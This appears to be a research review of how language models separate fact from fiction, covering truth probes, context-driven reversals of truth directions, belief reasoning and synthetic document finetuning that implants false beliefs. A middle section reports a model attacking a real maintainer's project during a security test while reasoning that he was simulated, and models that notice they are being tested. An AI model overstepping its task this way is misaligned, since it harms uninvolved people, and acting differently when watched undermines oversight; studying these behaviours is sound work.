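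It is just as easy to mistake a true claim for a false one. Wood frogs can freeze in winter, with no heartbeat, and hop away in spring. Time passes slightly faster on a mountain than at sea level. Both claims are true, but most people wouldn't expect them. Lepori and colleagues' impossible events include people with wings and cakes baked in freezers, which conflict with both science and common sense. The vectors could therefore be tracking what people find impossible rather than what is impossible. They closely fit people's answers, but we would expect that in either case.

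A sentence can also be true when its literal meaning is impossible. Children don't give off light, but a teacher can truthfully call a child bright. *Contrastive Projection* found no single marker for figurative language in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. A metaphorical "bright" led to words such as "gifted", while a metaphorical "cold" led to words about mood. The study covers only four adjectives, but it gives reason to doubt that a model must have one general signal for language that isn't literally true.

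The names in Nutter and colleagues' test are better evidence that models don't confuse fiction with impossibility. The fictional people include Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, and Atticus Finch, the lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Both could have been real people, yet Qwen3-14B gave each of them a p below 0.5, so the model must be using what it has learned about these characters. That knowledge won't help it with a realistic novel it wasn't trained on.

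### Testing science against science fiction

None of these studies directly compares scientific claims with science-fictional ones. The nearest evidence comes from Sutradhar and Roger, who paired real things with fictional ones. Around half of their 24 pairs with known fiction involve science fiction, and in several of them the two things share a subject. For example, they paired the Death Star with the International Space Station, and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Qwen3-8B separated these pairs almost perfectly despite the shared subjects.

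Sorting famous names is much easier than sorting claims, though. A model may have read many times that Skynet comes from a film. A claim such as "dilithium crystals regulate the engines of a starship" is harder to sort. It is true in *Star Trek*, and it appears in many texts that don't mention that the crystals are invented. It also sounds like engineering, so its style doesn't show that it is fictional.

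A direct test would need at least four kinds of statement about the same subjects:

- Scientific claims that sound ordinary, such as that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.
- Scientific claims that sound impossible, such as that time passes faster there.
- Claims from well-known science fiction, such as the one about dilithium.
- Newly invented claims. One of the false facts in Sutradhar and Roger's collection is that physicists have discovered a "chrono force" which acts only on very fast particles.

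A model that relied on familiarity would accept the claim about dilithium and reject the one about the chrono force. A model that relied on what sounds possible would reject the claim about time. To get all four right, a model would have to accept both scientific claims, reject the chrono force, and treat the dilithium claim as true only in *Star Trek*. The researcher should also include recent discoveries, because a model might not be able to distinguish a real result published after its training ended from an invention like the chrono force. The best answer in that case would be that it doesn't know.

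## How context changes what a model treats as true

The claim about dilithium crystals is a good answer in a conversation about *Star Trek* but a bad one in an engineering exam, so a model has to work out from the context which answer someone wants. But researchers fit most truth probes on single statements without any preceding text. The same statement may produce a different activation when it follows a false premise, a story or a long conversation.

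### A premise before the statement

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied very short contexts. They placed one or more premises before a statement and measured how a probe's score for the statement changed. Some of their examples describe a picture, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" followed by the statement "The children are wet". Others come from school science, where the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere helps determine when its days are shortest.

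The model never sees a picture, so it can't determine from its training whether these children are wet. The statement can only be true according to the description, much as a sentence about Orrin Veltask could only be true according to a story about him.

The text also marks each premise as correct or incorrect. The table gives the average probability that the statements are true, according to one probe of Llama-2-7B. This probe is a logistic regression fitted to examples whose premises were all marked correct.

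| Premises before the statement | School science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, marked correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supporting, marked incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicting, marked incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Contradicting, marked correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Premises marked correct had a large effect in the right direction. They also affected a probe fitted without premises, but less strongly. For school science statements, that probe's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. So a truth direction found with isolated statements also reflects what the surrounding text implies.

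The second row is less encouraging. If it's incorrect that four children are playing in some water, we no longer have much reason to think the children are wet, so the score should fall to around 0.5, but for pictures it stayed at 0.81. The probe was probably responding to the association between water and wetness, the same weakness that makes probes fail on statements with "not".

Irrelevant sentences also moved the scores. For the probe in the table, an unrelated premise in school science changed the score 58 per cent as much as a relevant one, ignoring the direction of the change. For the probe fitted without premises, the figure was 90 per cent. Some of the apparent sensitivity to context is therefore a reaction to having any text in front of the statement.

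Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model follows a text's marking of a premise as correct or incorrect, or relies on what it learned in training. For example, if a text marks "New York is in the northern hemisphere" as incorrect, a model could accept that marking or ignore it. A reader of fantasy novels mostly needs to accept what the text says, while a fact-checker mostly needs to rely on prior knowledge. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the post-trained version leaned further towards accepting the text's marking than the base version did. This makes some sense, because an assistant often has to accept what a user stipulates.

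Finally, they moved the activations of premises in Llama-2-13B away from "true". The probe's scores for statements that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its scores for statements that contradicted them rose. The model therefore seems to use this direction, at least in part, to work out what follows from what it has read, much as a reader who learns that Frodo has the Ring concludes that Gandalf doesn't have it.

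### Measuring truth during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks truth directions through much longer contexts, mainly in the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers first had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right. This made "yes" and "no" right equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one answer. They removed ambiguous questions by hand.

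Some of the questions were generic and covered basic science or what kind of system the model is. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation. For a conversation about machine consciousness, one question was "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activation at the answer. This let them compare the right and wrong answers regardless of which one Gemma would have chosen. They fitted a probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

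To summarise the results, they calculated a margin, which is the sum over all questions of

(score of the right answer) − (score of the wrong answer).

Suppose the right answer to one question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, while the right answer to another scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The margin is the sum of the differences between right and wrong scores, 3 + 2 = 5. If a conversation leaves the first pair unchanged but changes the second to −2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, the margin becomes 3 − 5 = −2. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher overall, but the probe may still score the right answer higher on some questions, as it does here on the first.

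### Opposite day

In the first test, the user says that today is opposite day and asks the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow. In one, the model replies that the Earth is larger than the sun.

Before the announcement, the probe cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones on generic science questions outside its training data. The announcement weakened this separation, and after the two examples it reversed. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B.

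Gemma answered 99 per cent of the general factual questions correctly without any context and 11.8 per cent on opposite day, when it was supposed to give wrong answers. A model that could no longer tell true answers from false ones would have scored about 50 per cent, so Gemma must still have been using the right answers to find the wrong ones. The probe had apparently been tracking which answer was appropriate. In ordinary use, that is hard to distinguish from truth because post-training teaches a model to answer truthfully.

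The researchers therefore fitted a second probe on generic questions, both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and gave each answer the same label in both cases. They labelled "The Earth is larger than the sun" false even when the prompt made it the expected answer. The new probe could succeed only by finding a direction that stayed the same when the expected behaviour reversed. They used this probe for the remaining tests.

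### Consciousness and chakras

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's side. One was part of a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in the body according to some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god.

The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

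| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe's scores changed in a similar way. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same through both conversations. The margin for questions about the topic became negative in both, meaning the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones, even though it was designed to stay accurate on opposite day.

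The results on consciousness depend on which answers are counted as correct. The researchers treated a denial of qualia as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. They included the more extreme chakras conversation because its questions have less ambiguous answers. In that conversation, Gemma got every question wrong.

The effect also spread a little beyond the topic, to questions related to claims made in the conversation. After the chakras conversation, in which Gemma called itself a god, it correctly answered only 63.3 per cent of questions about what kind of system it is. The researchers had classed these questions as generic, but the claim to be a god is relevant to them.

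The scores reversed in much the same way when the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, so the replayed script did not cause the reversal. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where the probe first became reliable, and persisted in later layers. A 12-billion-weight version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect, and a 4-billion-weight version showed hardly any, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of a long context. Burns and colleagues' method, which finds a direction without labels, was even less reliable. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance on generic questions as well.

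An earlier conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. The intervention kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation, so a developer couldn't establish that steering is safe by testing it on one long conversation.

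### After a science fiction story

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a long story full of false claims would also reverse Gemma's truth direction, as it should if the direction simply followed whatever the model had read most recently. They used two science fiction stories, each presented as the model's reply to a user who had asked for one. One is about a civilisation that lives inside the sun, and the other is about a language model, with the same name as the one being tested, that becomes conscious.

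The first story hardly changed the scores for questions related to it. The second changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had. Similarly, a person who has just finished a novel about people living in the sun would still say that nobody lives there. The model seems to treat a story someone requested differently from claims the assistant has made in its own voice.

The stories differed from the conversations in other ways, though. In the chakras conversation, the assistant adopts its position over several turns with a user, whereas each story is a single reply. There were also only two stories. A cleaner comparison would present the same text once as a conversation the assistant has had and once as a chapter of a novel about an assistant. If only the first version reversed the scores, the fictional frame would have to explain the difference.

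The researchers could also ask questions about the story itself. "Does anyone live inside the sun?" and "In the story, does anyone live inside the sun?" have different answers, and a competent reader gets both right. A model that had disregarded the story would get only the first right.

### Playing a part or losing track

Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers on the Gemma study, had already proposed with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in 2023 that we should think of chatbots as playing characters. We can then say that the character in the conversation believes in chakras without saying that the model does. The helpful assistant is also a character, one whose statements are supposed to be true of the actual world. A truth probe fitted on the assistant's answers might therefore detect what is true for whichever character is speaking, and we could distinguish this from detecting what is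 actually true only when the character changed.

A less reassuring reading is that the conversation overwrites the model's sense of what is true. The change would end with the conversation, because a conversation doesn't alter the model's weights as further training would.

One of the experiments on Gemma favours the role-play reading. The researchers replayed a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on who was speaking. A reader of a play constantly makes this kind of adjustment, whereas a belief would not normally reverse every time somebody else spoke. A script written by another model also had about the same effect as a conversation Gemma had produced itself, which fits role play too.

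The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier claims. The scores moved a long way back towards the right answers, but the margin didn't become positive. If the model had only been playing a part, the scores should have recovered completely. Perhaps one exchange was too little to outweigh the rest of the conversation, or the earlier claims still had some influence on what the model treated as true.

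Gemma's truth direction still worked on the question of whether sound can travel through a vacuum after the assistant had declared itself a god, so the conversation can't have reversed the direction as a whole. The stability of such generic facts shows that the change was local, but it is compatible with either pretence or persuasion. On Lewis's account, a reader of fiction would keep these beliefs, but a sincere convert to chakras would keep them too.

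To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether Gemma's activations still contained the real-world answer about chakras while the assistant was preaching. Lampinen and colleagues tracked directions fitted on generic questions, and another direction could have preserved the answer. Models can keep two perspectives apart in simpler cases. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wentao Zhu and others that used short stories in which a character may be mistaken. Linear probes could read both the character's belief and the truth in the story from the activations. Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic models computed both the true and the false answer, whichever author they were imitating. These results make role play the more plausible reading, although nobody has shown that Gemma kept both answers about chakras.

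Searle's novelist can rely on conventions that her readers share. Somebody who asks a chatbot for spiritual advice hasn't agreed to any such convention, so a false answer will mislead them even if the model is only playing a part.

### What somebody believes

A report of what someone believes, like a report of what happens in a novel, can be true even when the claim it reports is false. "Mary believes that bats are blind" can be true although bats can see, but "Mary knows that bats are blind" can't be true, because nobody can know something false. A model that handles these sentences correctly has to keep track of what a claim depends on.

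Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models on 13 tasks of this kind. In some, the model has to judge whether a statement is true, and in others it has to recognise what somebody believes, whether or not the belief is correct. For example, if a user writes that he believes bats are blind and asks whether he believes it, the right answer is yes. Other tasks concern knowledge, and the researchers found that the models did not reliably apply the rule that a person can know something only if it is true.

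The models recognised another person's false beliefs 80.7 per cent of the time, but the user's only 54.4 per cent of the time. The logic is the same in both cases, so an inability to separate belief from truth can't by itself explain the failures.

A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models.

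| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction when a user's belief is false instead of true | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction when another person's belief is false instead of true | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped making mistakes about other people's false beliefs, but had improved little on the user's own. According to Nature Asia, models tended to correct the user's facts when they should have acknowledged the user's belief. This suggests a habit from post-training, in which an assistant learns to correct users who say something false, and may do so even when they have asked about something else. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same models on these questions would test this directly.

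The habit can still do harm. A psychiatrist describing a patient's delusion needs a model that can recognize what the patient believes without endorsing or disputing it. A model that tells a novelist her narrator is wrong about the moon makes a mistake similar to disputing the delusion.

Developers have since replaced the models that produced these results. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* lists Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, in the newer group. More recent models do better on related tests, though those tests measure slightly different things.

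*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) includes a task with two characters. One holds a false belief about an object's colour, the other knows the true colour, and the model has to report what the second character thinks the first one believes. Both colours appear in the text in a random order, so a model can't pass by copying the most recent one. Base models failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion weights, and tended to give the true colour. Post-trained models passed from about 7 billion weights upwards, and the most advanced models made no errors. The paper cautions that the base models may compute the right answer without giving it when they complete a text.

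That success doesn't show how robust the ability is, because every item in the task has the same form. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a benchmark that tests the same underlying question in several ways. A model might correctly state what a person believes but fail to list everyone who could answer a question about it. On the strictest measure, which requires correct answers to all the variants, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people.

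Results for smaller models are more mixed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined 41 models with publicly available weights and found that only 34 per cent were sensitive to what a character in a story knew, such as whether the character had seen something happen.

### Whether the distinction guides action

Questions about Mary's beliefs and Gemma's qualia test what a model writes when asked. A model could answer them all correctly and still recommend athelas, a fictional healing plant from Tolkien, for an infected cut.

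A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model treated the people involved as simulated characters. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. This mistake is the opposite of the one about athelas, because the model treated something real as fictional.

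In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had just lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. They replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

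After about four edits that added evidence, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and outside the task. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The rate fell to 3 runs out of 25 only when the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack.

So the model had the information it needed to tell a real person from a simulated one, and used it when asked, but didn't act on it in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks with many steps, though they didn't know enough about that training to confirm it.

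The model's explanations were also one-sided. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it sometimes argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, even though many human programmers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, because that conclusion would let the model finish its task. Random confusion about what is real should have produced some bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

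Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared often went ahead with an attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. In many of these runs, the models never mentioned possible harm in their reasoning, so they may not have considered whether the target was real until they were asked.

The replays are awkward evidence for studying fact and fiction because they really were simulations. A model that suspected this was right, and its attack could not hurt anyone. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it often recognised that its surroundings were artificial. They think this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5. The original incident shows that Mythos 5 could make the same judgement about a real person.

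Newer models may have improved. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to notice that they might be in a test, so they may have become better at respecting real people or at recognising when a situation is staged and they are being watched.

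## What training on invented documents does to a model

Further training can change what a model treats as true in every later conversation. Safety researchers sometimes do this on purpose. For example, they may need to make a model believe that nobody is testing it to find out how it behaves under that belief. They usually use synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that present a chosen claim as true. Because the researchers know which claims they invented, they can check what else in the model changes.

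### From a false claim to a changed model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, normally one at a time. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

The researchers begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict all of this text, as in its original training. The training produces a set of changes to add to the model's weights, so researchers can later add the same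 changes to a different version of the model.

Training on paraphrases of the original description was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model applied the claim to related problems much more often after training on many kinds of document.

A fake textbook imitates sincere assertion without any of the conventions that a novelist shares with readers, so these documents are not fiction in Searle's sense. A model that accepts the claim about cakes makes the same kind of mistake as the newspaper readers Janet Cooke misled. An implanted belief therefore does not by itself show that a model confuses fact with fiction.

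### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measured how closely an implanted claim behaves like the rest of what a model knows. They first checked whether the trained models used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. The models usually applied the false claim. They also gave it in answer to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

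The researchers compared this training with two simpler methods. The first used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, and the prompted model applied the claim in related tasks much as the trained models did. The second, direct editing, changes the weights that link one thing to another, such as cake baking to 350°F. It often implanted only one aspect of a claim, and the edited models mostly failed to use the claim elsewhere.

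To challenge the false claims, the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer according to what they really believed. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the claim, while trained models mostly kept asserting it, except for some of the most implausible claims. Extra reasoning made little difference. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake documents wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F. Implanted claims were at least as robust in larger models as in smaller ones.

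The researchers then applied ordinary truth probes, fitted on general knowledge, to the models' activations. The probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. But the probes did the same for prompted models, which abandoned the claim under pressure, so this result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter test used Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They fitted probes on statements about these and other subjects, labelled by whether they were actually true, and tested each probe on a subject it had not been fitted on. A probe that still identified a false claim must have relied on some difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge.

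| Kind of claim | Example | Could the stricter probes identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Event before the model's training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

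The probes may not have detected disbelief. One that the researchers examined relied partly on signals for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The generated documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected this feature of their style.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model with an implanted belief may only be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role play. When they told a model not trained on the invented documents to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on ordinary questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The trained models did well in both cases. But context does matter for egregious claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to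 solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to find mistakes in a text.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a warning to the training documents. At the top of each one, they put a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also summarised the claims and identified the parts that were wrong, and another labelled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

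The notices weakened the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the contents were false. Replacing the documents' invented experts and institutions with famous real ones made no difference, which counts against the idea that models mainly learn from sources that seem reliable.

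A notice that a document is invented works differently when a model reads the document than when it trains on it. When the model answers a question about the document, the notice is part of its input and can affect every later step of the calculation. During training, the algorithm only adjusts the weights to make each next word more probable. If the document gives 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, the adjustment makes "450" more probable after words about baking cakes, and the notice is only one part of the context that the model could link to that number.

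A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose the preference for "450" over "350" is

x = a + b × L,

where L is 1 if the notice is present and 0 if it isn't, and the probability of "450" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, a is −4 and b is 0, so the probability is 0.02 either way. Every training document carries the notice, so each step of training raises a and b by the same amount. When their sum reaches 4, a has risen to 0 and b to 4. The probability of "450" is now 0.98 with the notice and 0.5 without it, and nothing in the training text counts against the second result.

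Adding documents that lack the notice and give the correct temperature pushes a back towards −4, so b has to rise to about 8, and the model learns to give the false temperature only in marked documents. The web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed in probably couldn't have this effect, because few of them would have mentioned baking temperatures.

One kind of label did work, a system prompt that set out the false claims, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers trained a model on conversations with this prompt and then removed the prompt, the model did not accept the claims. Conversations that just called the claims false protected the model only from egregious ones, so the instruction to pretend must have made the difference. The instruction worked less well in documents than in conversations.

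Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed the part of the model that handles role play and left its ordinary answers unchanged. The simplified model also helps explain the result. A language model that is already pretending gives "450" a high probability, so its prediction error is small and its weights hardly need to change. At a probability of 0.98, each training step is about 55 times smaller than at 0.02. The result also fits Walton's view that fiction depends on an invitation to imagine rather than on falsehood.

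### How Harry Potter became half real

Nutter and colleagues looked for side effects on the model's other knowledge. They trained four models on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI assistant, PRISM-4. In each model's documents, PRISM-4 has a different unusual habit, such as promoting itself.

They then asked whether unrelated things were real or fictional. The average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. For the Tyrell Corporation, the company that makes androids in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Reality separation from made-up things fell from 0.874 to 0.314. Nutter and colleagues call this loss "reality drift".

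The drift came from the models classifying invented things as real, much as the documents had treated Nexus Research, rather than simply from confusion about what exists. On a large sample of the names, the average probability Qwen gave that real things exist stayed at about 91 per cent.

The forced choice between "real" and "fictional" exaggerates the problem for well-known stories. When Qwen answered freely after training, it treated known fiction as real in 30 per cent of the replies that a judge could classify, compared with 0.9 per cent before training. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure after training was 18 per cent. The rates were higher for made-up names, at 58 per cent for Qwen and 65 per cent for Llama, although the judge could classify only about a third of Llama's replies about them.

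The content of the documents seems to matter too. Nutter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Separation from made-up things then fell only to 0.674, averaged over five claims. Most of these claims are about real people and things, so the model could learn them without accepting a new name as real.

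Training hardly changed how the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated known fiction, which it considered 1.2 per cent likely to be real before training and 2.1 per cent after. Its rating for made-up things rose from 5.7 to 15.4 per cent. The model's size may have helped, but the training also worked less well on it. It rated Nexus Research and its assistant only 73 per cent likely to be real, compared with about 95 per cent for the smaller models, and the researchers had not tuned the method for it.

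### Moving the change from one model to another

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents were interfering with post-training. So they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model, a method they call grafting. Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the post-trained model. If training on the documents raises the base model's weight to 2.3, the change is 0.3, and the grafted model's weight is 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8.

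| Model | Separation from made-up things | Separation from known fiction | Probability that Nexus Research and PRISM-4 are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B, usual method | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.697 | 0.630 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 0.780 | 0.865 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, usual method | 0.226 | 0.503 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 0.661 | 0.812 | 0.98 |

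Grafting implanted the belief at least as strongly and prevented most of the drift on made-up things. On OLMo-3-32B Instruct, preventing the drift depended on learning the changes before post-training, not just on an earlier version of the model. Those changes lowered the final model's separation only from 0.721 to 0.695, while changes learned at any of three stages of post-training lowered it to between 0.418 and 0.487.

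One could object that grafting does less damage because it changes the model less. The grafted Llama models showed the trained habits much more weakly, scoring 42.5 out of 100 compared with 74.6 for the usual method. An experiment with document tags on Qwen3-14B helps answer this objection.

A document tag is a short marker at the start of every training document. The tag is part of the model's input, but the model doesn't learn to produce it, and later conversations don't contain it. Slocum and colleagues used tags in their main experiments to stop models from bringing up implanted claims in unrelated conversations. Nutter and colleagues tested how tags affect reality drift, and they also multiplied the learned changes by 1.5 to strengthen the trained habits. The table gives averages over the four habits.

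| Method | Separation from made-up things | Strength of the habit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, no tags | 0.31 | 61 |
| Usual method, tags | 0.60 | 49 |
| Usual method, tags, changes × 1.5 | 0.19 | 67 |
| Grafting, no tags | 0.70 | 54 |
| Grafting, tags | 0.82 | 44 |
| Grafting, tags, changes × 1.5 | 0.56 | 67 |

Tags prevented about half of the drift under the usual method, as we might expect if the model ties part of what it learns to the tag. They also weakened the habit, and strengthening the changes to restore it brought back more drift than before. But when both methods produced an equally strong habit (67), the grafted models kept a separation of 0.56, compared with 0.19 for models trained the usual way, so weaker changes can't fully explain grafting's advantage.

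### Tying each claim to a statement in the prompt

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Sutradhar and Roger, makes the link between a document and its source much more explicit. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about more than 1,000 false claims. A labelled field before each document stated its claim, and only the words of the document counted towards the prediction error. With so many claims, a model can reduce its error by learning one general rule to treat whatever the field contains as true.

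The researchers also included documents with true claims in the field, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions with the field empty or missing. They then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on. In one test, the field contained the claim that Tom Hanks had retired from acting to run a pottery business in Maine. When asked about Hanks's upcoming films, the model replied that there were none and supplied a name for the business, Hanks Pottery.

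An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did so 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

This training did less damage than the usual method to the model's ability to distinguish fact from fiction. The middle row of the table is an average over 25 models, each trained on documents about one claim.

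| Qwen3-8B | Separation from made-up things | Separation from known fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Trained on one claim | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Trained with claims in the prompt | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The stated claim may have protected the model by letting it predict each document without a general change in what counts as real. The ordinary questions may also have helped, since the models trained on one claim had no such questions.

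It is less clear whether the model believes the claims. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They applied it to the activation just after the model had read the field, and counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the difference had almost disappeared.

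But the training also made the model less likely to flag falsehoods outside the field. When the researchers put well-known false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. A low count could also mean that the model accepts a premise temporarily, as a reader does with a novel. Running the lens on a familiar story would help show whether the lens can distinguish temporary acceptance from belief.

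The model's behaviour is also ambiguous. In one test, it still maintained the false claim after two rebuttals in 47 per cent of conversations, while the original model almost never did. Models trained on a single claim did so more often. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the rate to 55 per cent, but they warn that it may only have taught the model to hide its source. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 per cent of the claims, but mostly by openly following the prompt. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time.

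### A shallow boundary or a damaged one

These results could mean that models distinguished only shallowly between real and invented things even before this training. Documents about an unrelated software company can make a model treat Harry Potter as real, though a person who knew he was fictional would not change their mind after reading them. A clear warning also does little to stop a model from learning a plausible falsehood.

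The alternative is that models learn a real distinction, and this unusual kind of training damages it or disrupts how they use it. The best evidence comes from Llama's activations. Nutter and colleagues took truth probes fitted before the training and applied them to statements about which things exist. The model's answers had changed drastically, but the probes still ranked real things above unreal ones almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.82, down from 0.84, although the gap between the average scores narrowed. The activations still contained most of the information, but the model no longer used it in the same way.

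Later training also restored much of the distinction. Nutter and colleagues trained the same Llama models further on conversations designed to hide their habits. After one version of this training, the share of classifiable replies that treated made-up things as real fell from 65 to 22 per cent, and the share for known fiction fell from 18 to 3 per cent. The models still treated Nexus Research or its assistant as real in 84 per cent of replies, so they hadn't just forgotten the documents. Another version lowered the first two shares only to 52 and 9 per cent.

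The damage seems greater in Qwen3-14B, where the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Even so, its average probability for known fiction remained well below that for real things. If the boundary were made only of memorised labels, I would expect it to fail more completely, and grafting to do no better than the usual method.

The distinction between fact and fiction helps a model sort what it has learned, but it doesn't reliably keep the model from learning false claims. This is why notices that the claims were false had so little effect when the claims were plausible.

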